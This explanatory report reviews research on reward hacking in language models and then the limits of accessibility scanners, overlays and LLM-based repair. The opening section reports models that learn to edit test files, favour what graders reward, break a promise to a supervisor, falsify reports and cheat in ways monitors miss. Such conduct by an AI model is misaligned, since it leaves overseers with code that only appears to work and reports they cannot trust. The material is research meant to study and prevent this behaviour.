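Zhang's result is also consistent with the collapse in clean passes that the Qwen Team reported. Zhang's models wrote short programs and had no web access, no project history and no test files to edit, so they could benefit from gaps in the tests only by making a mistake that happened to pass. Qwen-Turbo could take actions that led to the answer, and those actions worked on task after task.

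A developer can find most of the problems before training begins, at least for passive gaps. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and noted which exercises had passing programs that failed the extra tests. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those exercises were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false passes.

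### Effects beyond the training tasks

A model that learns to pass tests by taking shortcuts may also behave differently in other situations. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, a broader tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. A model could learn to skip difficult tests without becoming reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its users whenever the grader and the users agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which graders reward one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then asked both copies to write code. If the style changes to match what graders supposedly reward, the model is following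 the grader.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over the run.

The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke its promise 9% of the time after reading that graders reward honesty and leadership wants finished tasks. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify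 reports, showed the same pattern.

These results come from a single training run and concern reinforcement learning in general, so they can't isolate the effect of rewarding false passes. Two other models provide more direct evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. In a simple test of Python style, switching the grader's supposed preference changed the results by an average of 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and by 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the change was 2 points before this training and 15 after it.

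The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests. But the experiment compared these models with the original ones. Comparing the cheating models with models that had received the same amount of training on tests they couldn't edit would show how much of the increase came from cheating.

Following a grader's taste in coding style is harmless in itself. Khursheed and colleagues looked for worse behaviour and a way to prevent it. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same series, to follow a set of written rules, including never to game an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for passing coding tasks it could cheat on. They measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution fails.

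On one set of these tasks, the cheating rate of the model without the rules rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the rules also learned to cheat, even when about a quarter of each training step rewarded them for following the rules. But on simple writing tasks with an obvious way to game the grading, the rule-trained models cheated about half as often as the model without the rules. Their cheating was harder to catch on one of the two coding benchmarks, apparently because they cheated on tasks where monitors have more trouble spotting it.

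The damage outside coding was slight. The models took harmful actions a little more often in a simulated workplace, and one of them lied more on factual questions. Lying also rose after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that were not designed to be easy to cheat on, so rewarded cheating may not be the cause. Extreme misbehaviour stayed close to zero. The models were small, and every coding task in the training allowed cheating, so the results may not apply to a large model that encounters loopholes only occasionally.

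MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, found a larger effect: training a model on overt reward hacking made it misbehave on unrelated prompts. One partial remedy is to change the instructions during training so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with them. If that conflict causes the misbehaviour to spread, rewarding an agent for looking up a forbidden answer could do more harm than rewarding an honest attempt with an undetected bug, even though both earn the same reward. Zhang raises this possibility for the MBPP models, whose wrong programs looked like honest attempts, but doesn't test it.

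## How much of accessibility can an automated checker see?

An accessibility scanner mostly inspects a page's code, whereas a test suite runs the program. The scanner doesn't carry out a visitor's tasks, such as reading an article or booking a ticket. It can test only part of WCAG, and even a page that meets WCAG may be hard to use, so a passing result doesn't show that visitors can use the page.

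### One rule, one piece of text

Colour contrast suits automation better than most accessibility requirements because WCAG defines it with a formula. For each piece of text, a scanner does roughly this:

1. Read the text's colour, size and weight from the page as the browser displays it, and find the colour behind the text.
2. Convert both colours to luminance, a measure of brightness that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white.
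3. Add 0.05 to each luminance and divide the larger number by the smaller. The resulting contrast ratio is between 1 and 21.
4. Compare the ratio with WCAG's minimum, which is 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text.

The mid-grey `#757575`, used for ordinary text, can lead to any of three results:

| Background | Contrast ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4.6 | Pass |
| Dark grey (`#202124`) | 3.5 | Violation |
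| A video | Changes with the picture | A person has to check |

Roselli (2023), in *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, found that the hint text in a sign-up form on a popular site's home page was too faint to meet WCAG in the dark theme. None of the five free scanners in the comparison reported it. Scanners test a page only in its current state, so a scan of the light theme can't find a fault that appears only in the dark one.

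The same page had white text over a video. Roselli compared one caption with the darkest part of the area behind it, which is most favourable to white text, and still got a contrast ratio of only 1.2. An older release of the axe browser extension, which runs axe-core, listed eight elements whose contrast needed human review. The newer release that Roselli tested no longer had a "needs review" category, so a developer using it wouldn't have known anything was left to check.

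### What scanners miss in WCAG

Roselli's manual review of that page found 37 WCAG failures, while the scanners found between none and five. The scanners missed a critical failure in which the last menu item moved off the screen at 200% zoom and visitors couldn't scroll to it. The review covered a single page, and Roselli admits that nobody double-checked it and that it may have been overzealous. But few people dispute that automated tools can't test all of WCAG. Roselli writes that the only companies claiming otherwise are those selling overlays, widgets that are supposed to make a site accessible.

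An older benchmark, Vigo, Brown and Conway's *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* (2013), used more pages and more reviewers. It compared six scanners with audits by three experts on nine pages from the websites of Australia's prime minister, the charity Vision Australia and Perth's public transport network. The scanners had rules for at most half of the success criteria in WCAG 2.0, the testable statements that make up the standard. They found between 14% and 38% of the violations, and some of the scanners that found the most also raised more false alarms. One of Vigo's colleagues restated the findings in *Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools Only Produce a 60-70% Correctness*, whose title gives the share of results that were correct.

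Karl Groves, an accessibility specialist, published a critique of the paper the week before the colleague's post came out, but the colleague hadn't read the critique. In *measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*, Groves objects to research that uses scanners unable to test the DOM, the live version of a page that a browser builds after running its scripts. Screen readers get their information from the DOM, so a scanner that reads only the original source code may be testing something no visitor encounters. Many current scanners do test the DOM, which is a good reason not to apply the 2013 percentages to them.

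Even with better access to the page, automated checkers are limited. Tenon, a scanner that Groves worked on, had 25 tests for the WCAG criterion on non-text content alone. Groves writes that Tenon still could never fully judge whether a page met that criterion, because a rule can't determine what an image was meant to convey.

In a more recent comparison on mobile apps, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (*ScreenAudit*, 2025) asked six accessibility experts, one of them blind, to examine screens from 14 popular Android apps using TalkBack, Android's screen reader. The experts found errors in 163 of the 306 elements. The researchers matched each type of error to WCAG criteria, then ran three tools: Google's Accessibility Scanner, the Android version of axe, and their own tool, ScreenAudit.

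ScreenAudit steps through a screen with a modified version of TalkBack and records every announcement. It then gives the transcript to GPT-4o and asks for accessibility errors. The table shows recall, the percentage of the experts' errors that each tool found:

| Type of error | Errors | Accessibility Scanner | Axe | ScreenAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing label | 39 | 69.2% | 56.4% | 94.9% |
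| Poor label | 42 | 26.2% | 5.3% | 40.5% |
| Structure and grouping | 54 | 20.4% | 4.0% | 83.3% |
| Headings | 16 | 0% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Functionality | 12 | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| All errors | 163 | 31.3% | 17.1% | 69.9% |

Axe couldn't run on one of the 14 screens, so its figures cover the other 13. ScreenAudit's recall averaged 69.2% over five runs with the same prompt.

The two rule-based scanners did best on missing labels, where a rule only has to check whether something exists. In Amazon Music, the "View More" button had a label, but it was the internal file name `res/drawable/ic_action_more.xml`, which TalkBack announced. Axe reported nothing, and Accessibility Scanner reported only that several clickable items were in the same place on the screen. ScreenAudit identified the file name as the problem.

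ScreenAudit also raised more false alarms. In the run shown in the table, it flagged about a third of the 143 elements where the experts had found no error, compared with 13% for Accessibility Scanner and 5% for axe. Its lead in recall is probably a little inflated, because the researchers tried five prompts and chose the one that did best on these same screens. Average recall across the five prompts was 62.2%, still twice that of Accessibility Scanner.

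A tool that relies on a screen reader's announcements can't find an element that the screen reader skips. In a train timetable app, TalkBack couldn't reach the button that swaps the departure and destination stations, so the button never appeared in the transcript and ScreenAudit missed it. Zhong and colleagues also excluded one app that screen readers couldn't operate at all, so the comparison leaves out the least accessible app they came across.

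All these recall figures are accurate only if the experts found every problem, which they may not have. ScreenAudit found at least four problems that the experts had missed but later confirmed. In a study of blind web users, Power and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with WCAG 2.0 in which expert evaluators missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported weren't real.

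### Problems that WCAG doesn't cover

In that study, *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues asked 32 blind people to do ordinary tasks on 16 websites, such as booking concert tickets or finding information about council tax. Ten people tried each site, saying aloud what they were doing and thinking. They rated each problem they ran into as cosmetic, minor, major or catastrophic.

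The participants encountered 1,383 problems, and the researchers found that WCAG 2.0 success criteria clearly addressed only 50.4% of them. So even a perfect WCAG 2.0 checker would have had no rule for about half of them.

Earlier research on WCAG 1.0 had similar results. In a British study, disabled people tried 913 tasks on 100 websites, and the guidelines did not cover 45% of the problems they reported. A smaller study, with seven users and two websites, found that the guidelines covered only 27% of the problems.

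Following WCAG's advice didn't always solve the problems it did cover. Power and colleagues report that "16.7% of websites" had used a recommended technique without solving the problem. The figure probably refers to problems rather than sites, since 16.7% of 16 sites isn't a whole number.

WCAG has three levels of conformance, from A (the most basic) to AAA. Only one of the 16 home pages met level AAA of WCAG 2.0, and participants still had 51 problems on that site, including six catastrophic ones. Digizen missed level A because of a single failure. It had 54 problems, and participants rated 31 of them catastrophic.

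Conformance seemed to help up to a point. The four sites that failed WCAG 1.0 averaged 151 problems each, compared with 65 for the eight sites at level A and 66 for the four at the stricter level AA. The difference between failing and meeting level A was statistically significant, but sites at level AA did no better than those at level A. Developers who take basic accessibility seriously may also design better sites in general, so conformance may not explain all of the difference. Only four sites met any level of WCAG 2.0, too few for a useful comparison.

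These websites are now well over a decade old, and W3C has since added criteria to WCAG, so the share for a modern web app could be higher or lower than 50.4%.

As a rough estimate, if WCAG failures accounted for half of the problems people had, a scanner that found 31% of those failures would find about 16% of the problems. This estimate combines figures from Android apps and much older websites, and assumes that scanners detect trivial and serious problems equally well. Zhong and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, in which blind and partially sighted people encountered 40 types of problem on mobile websites and apps, and automated checkers detected only four. Confusing functions and inconsistent navigation were among the common problems that the checkers didn't cover.

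WCAG may not be the best guide for a language model either. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of WCAG guidelines in place of their own general advice, recall fell from 69.9% to 59.5%. They suggest that the guidelines may be too abstract and technical for the model to use well.

### Labels that exist but don't help

Calò and colleagues studied attributes that are present but uninformative, using 300 web pages generated by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The same three models then judged the pages, using each page's code and a prompt describing six types of fault: poor alt text, vague links, generic button labels, headings that don't match their sections, inaccurate ARIA labels and generic form labels.

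The judges reported 541 such faults, nearly two per page. Generic buttons and vague links such as "Read more" each made up roughly a quarter of them. These labels may make sense to someone who can see what is next to them, but many screen reader users move directly from link to link and hear each label on its own. The shares are approximate because the counts in the paper's chart do not add up to 541.

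To find out how many faults the judges would miss, Calò and colleagues made 721 faulty versions of the pages, each with one planted fault. The judges found these percentages of them:

| Planted fault | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Link text | 92% | 94% | 81% |
| Button label | 82% | 92% | 82% |
| Heading that doesn't match its section | 83% | 78% | 51% |
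| ARIA label | 72% | 94% | 88% |
| Form label | 83% | 92% | 82% |
| All faults | 83.7% | 91.7% | 79.9% |

Placeholder alt text is easy to recognise on its own, but judging a heading requires comparing it with the text below it. Gemini found the most faults overall, but its count varied the most across repeated tests. GPT was the most consistent and found the fewest.

These results support the method more than they support the figure of 541. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a judge that flagged every element would have perfect recall. ScreenAudit, which also relies on a language model, flagged a third of the elements that had no faults on its screens. If Calò and colleagues' judges raised false alarms at a similar rate, many of the 541 reports could be mistaken. Real faults may also be subtler than planted ones, so the judges may have missed many. The paper reports no human check of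 all 541.

The human annotations are inconclusive. The four experts agreed with the models about as weakly as they agreed with one another, with a kappa of about 0.24 in both cases. On the planted faults, the models' agreement with the correct answers ranged from 0.69 to 0.94, while the experts averaged 0.23. The models may have scored higher because the planted faults follow obvious patterns that suit a model, or because the experts decided that some vague labels were clear enough in context. The scores therefore don't show that the models are better judges of accessibility. Calò and colleagues suggest using more annotators, particularly people who rely on assistive technology.

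Scanners can also detect some of these faults without a language model. Calò and colleagues write that `alt="image"` passes every automated check, but WAVE, a scanner from the accessibility organisation WebAIM, flags it. In *The WebAIM Million*, a yearly scan of the home pages of the million most popular websites, WebAIM (2025) found questionable or repetitive alt text on 13.4% of the images that had any. Examples were words like "image" and "graphic", file names, and text that repeated what was next to it. WebAIM also found vague links such as "click here" on 13.7% of the pages. A list of bad phrases is enough to catch these, but it won't catch a well-written description of the wrong photograph.

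### Perfect scores on unusable pages

In 2019, the web developer Manuel Matuzović deliberately built a page that almost nobody could use and that got full marks for accessibility. He tested it with Lighthouse, a tool in Google's Chrome browser that gives pages a score out of 100 based on a selection of axe-core's rules. Matuzović (2019), in *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, started with a simple, accessible page containing a heading, some text and a short form. He then made it worse for one group of visitors after another:

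- He hid the whole page from screen readers with the ARIA attribute `aria-hidden="true"`.
- He disabled every key on the keyboard, made the mouse pointer invisible and blocked clicks.
- For people who use Windows' high-contrast mode, he gave the text the same colour as the background.
- For everyone else, he made the page 97% transparent.

The score was still 100. Lighthouse later began to detect two of these tricks, and in 2021 Matuzović found ways around both. It now reported an error when a hidden part of the page contained links or buttons that a keyboard user could reach, so he made them unreachable. It also reported the faint text as a contrast failure, so he used a different instruction to produce the same effect:

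```
body { opacity: 0.03; }            /* Lighthouse reports low contrast */
body { filter: opacity(0.03); }    /* Lighthouse reports no error */
```

In a later talk with the same title, transcribed on the conference-video site Conffab, he also tried the full axe extension and WAVE. Axe reported one error, that the page had no way to skip repeated content. He added a skip link, which normally lets keyboard users jump past a menu, but pointed it at a place that didn't exist. Axe then reported no errors, but WAVE reported a broken link. He made the link point to itself, and all three tools passed the page.

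Matuzović followed the repair loop by hand. Each time a scanner reported an error, he made a small change that removed the error without helping any visitor. His demonstration shows that such pages are possible, but not how common they are. Some of the same faults occur by accident. WebAIM found that one in ten skip links on popular home pages was broken. Matuzović uses scanners regularly and doesn't blame them. He objects to developers who stop testing when they see a perfect score, even though Lighthouse displays a recommendation for manual testing beside it.

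A page can also get a perfect score and still fail, even when its developers were trying to make it accessible. *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (Jahangir and Ishii, 2026) describes a web page, generated by a language model, that helps blind people position themselves in front of a webcam. The page tracks the user's face and gives instructions when it is off-centre or too far away. It scored 100% in axe-core and Lighthouse.

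When the researchers tried the page with a screen reader, the instructions were overwhelming. The page used live regions, parts of a page whose changes a screen reader announces automatically. Their code was correct, but the face tracker updated them continuously, so announcements came faster than anyone could follow. The researchers fixed this by limiting spoken guidance to once every four seconds.

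The scanners tested the page's static structure, but the fault appeared only when the page was running. Jahangir and Ishii found it in their own manual tests and haven't yet run a study with blind users. The four-second limit may make the page bearable, but there is no evidence yet that blind people can use the page to line up a camera.

### What a count of errors can show

WebAIM's yearly scan is the best-known measure of accessibility across the web. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 detected errors per home page, up from 51 the year before. Ott's *this still not for everyone* (2026) reports that the share of home pages with at least one detected WCAG failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The share was 97.8% in 2019, the scan's first year.

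The most common errors are simple ones. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) lists low-contrast text on 83.9% of home pages, missing alt text on 53.1% and missing form labels on 51%. Missing alt text was down from 55.5% in 2025, while the other two errors had become more common.

Larger pages may explain part of the rise in errors. The average home page grew from 1,257 elements to 1,437 in a year, and errors per element fell slightly, from about 4.1% to 3.9%. WebAIM warns against relying on that ratio, because developers can lower it by adding harmless code without fixing any errors. Visitors to the average page still encounter more errors than they did a year earlier.

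WAVE reports an error only when it is very likely a WCAG failure and has a notable effect on users, so the survey is good evidence that at least roughly 95.9% of popular home pages fail WCAG. It can't show how many of the remaining 4.1% meet the standard. WebAIM says that a page without detected errors isn't necessarily accessible, and Matuzović's final page, which had no detected errors, is an example.

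The average is also a poor guide to how much trouble the errors cause. In 2025, 29.6 of the 51 errors on an average page were low-contrast text. Each faint caption counts as one error, and so does an unlabelled button that prevents a blind customer from paying. A site could halve its error count by darkening its text, which would help many people with low vision but not that customer.

In WebAIM's 2025 survey, home pages that used ARIA had an average of 57 errors, compared with 27 for those that didn't. Misused ARIA can cause faults. Of the ARIA menus WebAIM found, 35% introduced barriers because they lacked the necessary code. But pages with ARIA also tend to be more complex, so removing it wouldn't necessarily make them better. For a single site, a falling error count is useful evidence of improvement if developers fixed the faults and tried the page with a keyboard and screen reader, but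 much weaker evidence if the changes were made by a tool guided by the same scanner.

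## Did automatic accessibility widgets do what they promised?

An accessibility overlay is a script that a site owner adds to a website to change its pages in the visitor's browser. Vendors have sold overlays as a quick way to comply with WCAG. In independent tests, overlays corrected some simple faults, such as missing alt text, but left serious barriers in place and sometimes added new ones. Many blind people say overlays make websites harder to use.

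### What an overlay can and can't change

The site owner pastes one line of code into the site. When someone opens a page, the browser loads it and then runs the vendor's script. Perkins Access, which sells accessibility services, describes two kinds of overlay, and some products combine them:

- A toolbar lets visitors adjust things like text size and contrast for themselves.
- A background process looks for faults such as missing labels and edits the page as it loads.

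An overlay doesn't change the site's own code, as the American Foundation for the Blind points out. If the owner cancels the subscription, the repairs disappear. But many scanners test the live page, including the overlay's edits, so a label the overlay guessed counts as much as one a developer wrote.

Groves, in *Automated Lies, with one line of code*, an essay from about 2018, goes through the faults that scanners most often detect and considers which of them a script could repair. He found only one that a script could always fix, a link with a tooltip that repeats the link's own text. The script can simply delete the tooltip, which was only a minor annoyance anyway. The others depend on things that a script can't reliably work out:

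| Fault | What a script can try | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | Change the colours | What is behind the text, which may be a picture or an animation |
| Missing alt text | Describe the picture | Why the picture is there, or whether it is only decoration |
| Unlabelled form field | Use the nearest text | Whether that text belongs to the field |
| Table without headers | Mark the first row as headers | Whether the author meant the first row, the first column or both |
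| Vague link | Write new link text | What visitors will find when they follow the link |

Groves's scanner, Tenon, checked for about 2,500 failure conditions, while his repair tool, Mallet, had only about two dozen fixes that worked without configuration. He also sells manual accessibility services, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a correct description can still leave out what matters in a picture. In *Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens*, a talk about her master's thesis, Kubesch gives the example of an overlay on a music festival's website that described a photograph as "A group of people in a room" without mentioning that they were all holding instruments.

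### Testing sites with and without overlays

Hartman and Gorichanaz (2025), in *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, built two websites with known accessibility errors and tried three AI-powered overlays on them. The sites appeared more accessible in automated tests, but the researchers still found major errors when they used a keyboard and a screen reader. The overlays did best at adding alt text and correcting form fields, though even these repairs had substantial drawbacks.

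In a longer paper in *Future Imperfect*, Hartman and Gorichanaz (2026) report that severe errors remained even when an overlay rated a page "100% compliant". The overlay was rating its own repairs, so the score may mean only that it had fixed every error it could detect.

Kubesch tested overlays on a copy of the festival's website, which had 26 WCAG violations at levels A and AA. The overlays' automatic changes fixed two of them, but one overlay introduced two new violations through its heavy use of ARIA, so the total was still 26. Kubesch left the toolbars off for this test, so the count excludes any improvements visitors could have made with them.

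A scan could easily miss some of the side effects. One overlay turned bold text into headings, including a sentence in the middle of a paragraph and the cookie banner's text. Many screen reader users jump from heading to heading to get an overview of a page, and false headings make this much harder. An overlay also described a drawing of a human ear as "A close-up of a cat's face".

But one repair clearly worked. Some participants couldn't read text placed over a picture on the site, and an overlay made it legible by putting a black background behind the text. This avoids the difficulty Groves describes, because the script doesn't have to detect the picture's colours.

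### What blind and low-vision people reported

Blind visitors usually have their own screen reader running and know its keyboard shortcuts well. Some overlays include a screen reader mode, which can talk over the visitor's software, take over its shortcuts and interrupt navigation. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays* (Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara, 2024) reports that participants described all of these problems. The study surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people and included interviews with 12 of them.

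Of the 34 respondents who rated the overlay features they had used, 3 found them very effective, 7 somewhat effective, 8 not very effective and 16 not at all effective. Twenty of the 47 respondents had stopped visiting some sites, or visited them less, because of overlays. CREATE's *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024), which includes Shinohara's summary, reports that the most common reason was that the site had become less accessible. People couldn't always go elsewhere, since some sites belonged to utility companies. Some participants did benefit from adjusting the font size or contrast.

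About half of respondents (51%) reported that an overlay's screen reader had conflicted with their own. More reported a confusing reading order (64%) or missing and incorrect field labels (62%), but the sites may have had those faults before adding an overlay.

The survey relied on people's memories and didn't set them any tasks. Makati and colleagues recruited through disability organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind, and people with strong views on overlays may have been more likely to respond. The evidence that visits fell overall is also weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.028 fits a test only for a fall. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.057, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

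Kubesch watched 21 people with permanent visual impairments use websites with overlays. About a third of them never noticed an overlay. One overlay announced its screen reader mode in English on a German website. One participant saw a button with a stick figure but didn't know what it was for.

Participants who never noticed an overlay rated the sites as most usable. Ratings were lower among those who noticed one, still lower among those who opened it, and lowest among those who turned on its features. The overlays may have made the sites harder to use, but people who were already struggling may also have been more likely to look for help.

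Even so, seven participants wanted to use overlays in future, six of them alongside their existing tools. Eleven preferred to use only their own devices and browser settings. One person thought an overlay might help on someone else's computer, such as one in a hotel, where their own settings wouldn't be available. Kubesch suspects that much of the interest came from a desire for better access and the positive attitude of people who volunteer for such studies.

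### The FTC's case against accessiBe

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with accessiBe, the maker of the accessWidget overlay. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes advertisements in which accessiBe said its toolbar covered about 30% of WCAG's requirements and its AI handled the other 70%. The company promised compliance within 48 hours, for $490 a year, and said it would rescan each site every 24 hours to keep it compliant.

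The FTC alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsupported by evidence. It gave examples of faults on sites that used accessWidget:

- The alt text for a photograph of steak was "Brown bread on white ceramic plate".
- A site selling e-books had hidden the pictures of its featured books from screen readers.
- A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button.
- Keyboard users could enter a search box but couldn't leave it.
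- Screen readers announced nothing when a visitor added an item to the shopping cart.
- Some sites sent customers to another company's domain to pay or make a reservation. The overlay wasn't running there, and some customers may have been unable to finish.

The complaint doesn't give the share of sites with such faults, and nearly all popular websites have WCAG failures anyway. The examples are evidence that accessWidget didn't make every site compliant, but they don't show whether it made those sites better or worse. A more damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly all the sites with accessWidget that they checked by hand.

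The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had paid for reviews that looked independent. The company paid $1,900 for one on the website Webdesigner Depot and approved the text before publication.

Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order contains no findings of fact about how well accessWidget works. The commissioners approved the final version by three votes to none in April 2025. It lasts for at least 20 years, and its main terms are:

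- accessiBe must pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds to customers.
- It may not advertise that an automated product can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, without reliable evidence.
- Before customers pay, it must tell them that the product won't fix pages on other domains unless those domains use it too.
- It must disclose any payments to reviewers and other connections with them.

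The order defines reliable evidence as objective work by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. A clean scan probably wouldn't meet that definition, because the FTC's complaint cites experts who say no automated tool alone can determine whether a site is accessible.

Some members of the public wanted a larger payment. The FTC (2025) replied that the order was "comprehensive relief overall" and left it unchanged. accessiBe now advertises that more than 100,000 websites use its products, so the payment is at most about $10 per website. Any refunds will go to the businesses that bought accessWidget, not to visitors who couldn't use their sites.

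In *Reaffirming our commitment to accessibility*, accessiBe rejects the FTC's allegations and says that it settled to avoid a long legal process, that much of the FTC's information dated from 2019 to 2022, and that outside experts couldn't reproduce many of the alleged errors. The complaint doesn't name the faulty sites or give the dates of the tests, so an outsider can't easily check either account. But Hartman and Gorichanaz's results, published in 2025 and 2026, suggest that newer AI overlays still leave serious faults.

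### Why companies buy overlays

An overlay is much cheaper and quicker than having people repair a site. A comparison chart on accessiBe's website, reproduced in the complaint, listed manual services at up to $60,000 a year. The company also promised buyers an accessibility statement and certifications, and included a "litigation support package" in every plan. A manager worried about a lawsuit could therefore buy documents to show a lawyer without checking whether a blind customer could use the site.

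Web agencies also had a reason to recommend the product, because accessiBe gave them a 20% discount that they could pass on to clients or keep as a commission.

The person paying for the overlay is rarely the one who needs it. "The disabled person is absolutely not the customer", one participant told Makati and colleagues, adding that the vendors were "selling fear of lawsuits". If a visitor gives up and leaves, the site's scan results don't change, and the owner may never learn why.

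Overlays don't reliably prevent lawsuits either. The law firm Fredrikson reports that people have sued scores of accessiBe's customers over inaccessible websites. accessiBe replies that no customer has ever lost a court case because its accessWidget didn't support their site's accessibility. Both statements can be true, since a company that settles may have to pay without having lost in court.

A settlement can also set a goal that a scanner can't measure. *Overlays Underwhelm at ID24* (Roselli, 2022) quotes a settlement with the payroll company ADP that defines accessibility as access to the same information and "equivalent ease of use" for blind and low-vision people. Somebody has to watch people use a site to find out whether it meets that definition.

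In the US, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to meet WCAG at level AA. The Justice Department's rule for state and local governments under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires the same level. The FTC's order restricts how accessiBe sells its products, but it doesn't ban overlays or bind other vendors.

The European Union has separate accessibility directives for public bodies (2016/2102) and private businesses (2019/882, the European Accessibility Act), according to Munich's chamber of commerce. The duties for businesses began in June 2025, according to a report from the state parliament of Lower Saxony, Germany.

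Germany's federal and state monitoring bodies say that an overlay doesn't necessarily make an inaccessible website meet the legal requirements. German UPA, an association of usability professionals, quotes that assessment in its position paper *Positionspapier Barrierefreiheit-Overlays* (2025). Eye-Able, which sells such a tool, quotes the federal body's more favourable view that overlays can improve an already accessible site, for example by meeting extra criteria at level AAA.

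## Do language-model repairs make interfaces usable?

Unlike an overlay, a language model can edit a website's own code and read the text around a button before writing a label for it. In recent tests, models removed more than half of the violations scanners reported, and sometimes more than three quarters. It's much less clear whether people found the repaired pages easier to use. Aljedaani and Mollik (2026), in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, reviewed 33 studies and found that the evaluations often didn't directly involve disabled people. Two studies that asked screen reader users to try the results had 3 and 15 participants.

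### Repairing one page at a time

In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) gave 308 web pages with known accessibility faults to Kimi K2.5. In one condition, the model rewrote each page once. In the other, it had up to three attempts, and a program checked each one. An attempt passed if the new page had valid HTML, much the same structure as the original, and fewer axe-core violations.

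| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with fewer violations | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Pages with no violations left | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Pages that kept their structure | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Average violations per page (3.98 before) | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Total cost | $4.92 | $7.50 |

The extra attempts raised the cost by 52% without improving the results. The model passed the checks at its first attempt on 67% of the pages and at its second on 2%. On the other 31%, it failed all three attempts. Oyelayo and colleagues suggest that the feedback may have been too general, because it didn't tell the model which element had caused the failure.

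The structural check may also have rejected some good repairs. The most common fault was content outside any landmark, which axe-core found on 217 pages. Landmarks are labelled regions of a page, such as the navigation or the main content, that screen reader users can jump between. Adding one often means wrapping part of the page in a new element, which changes the page's structure. The share of pages that never passed is almost the same as the share whose structure changed, so this check probably caused most of the retries.

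Some changes were clearly harmful. On one page from the news site Ars Technica, violations rose from 17 to 24. The model had turned buttons into radio buttons, which let a user choose one option from a set, but had not grouped them. It had also hidden part of the page from screen readers but left the controls inside it reachable by keyboard. Oyelayo and colleagues conclude that the model is good at repairing single elements, such as an image without alt text, but poor at applying rules that depend on the whole page.

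### Two labels that contradict each other

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A11YRepair*, give an example of how repairs that work separately can conflict. A page had three icons for navigation with no text, so a screen reader couldn't announce what they were for. A repair tool dealt with them one at a time:

1. For the first two icons, the model added a `<title>`, which gives a drawing a short name, inside the code for each drawing.
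2. For the third icon, it added an `aria-label` at the point where the page inserts its icons. The icons share this code, so the new label also affected the first two.
3. Browsers give an `aria-label` priority over a `<title>`. The first two icons now contained one name but had a different accessible name.
4. The missing names were fixed, but the scanner reported two new violations because the names didn't match.

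People who control a computer by voice say the label they can see, and the software looks for a control with that accessible name. If the label and the name differ, the command may not work. A developer could have avoided the conflict by adding descriptions to all three icons in a single edit to the shared file.

Huang and colleagues tested three existing repair systems on 250 violations. When the systems received the whole scanner report at once, they cut the number of violations by only 12% to 32%. Handling one violation at a time raised the reduction to between 59% and 73%, but each system then introduced between 13 and 41 new violations, compared with at most 5 when it received the whole report.

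### Sixty projects and a check by hand

A11YRepair, the tool that Huang and colleagues built in response, repairs related faults together:

1. It runs a rule-based scanner from IBM and groups violations that are in the same part of the page. A language model adjusts the groups after looking at a screenshot.
2. It searches the project's source code for the files that produce each part.
3. It splits each group by the type of fault. Low contrast in small text and low contrast in large text go into separate groups, for instance, because WCAG sets a different minimum for each.
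4. The model writes one coordinated edit for each group. The tool keeps the edit only if the page still displays correctly and produces no new error messages.
5. It scans the repaired page again.

The researchers tested the tool on 147 pages from 60 open-source web projects, with 8,886 violations in total. For comparison, they ran GUIRepair, the best of the three existing systems.

| | Reduction in violations | New violations | Cost |
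|---|---|---|---|
| GUIRepair, whole report at once | 36.3% | 456 | $19 |
| GUIRepair, one violation at a time | 60.1% | 2,387 | $480 |
| A11YRepair | 76.8% | 679 | $160 |

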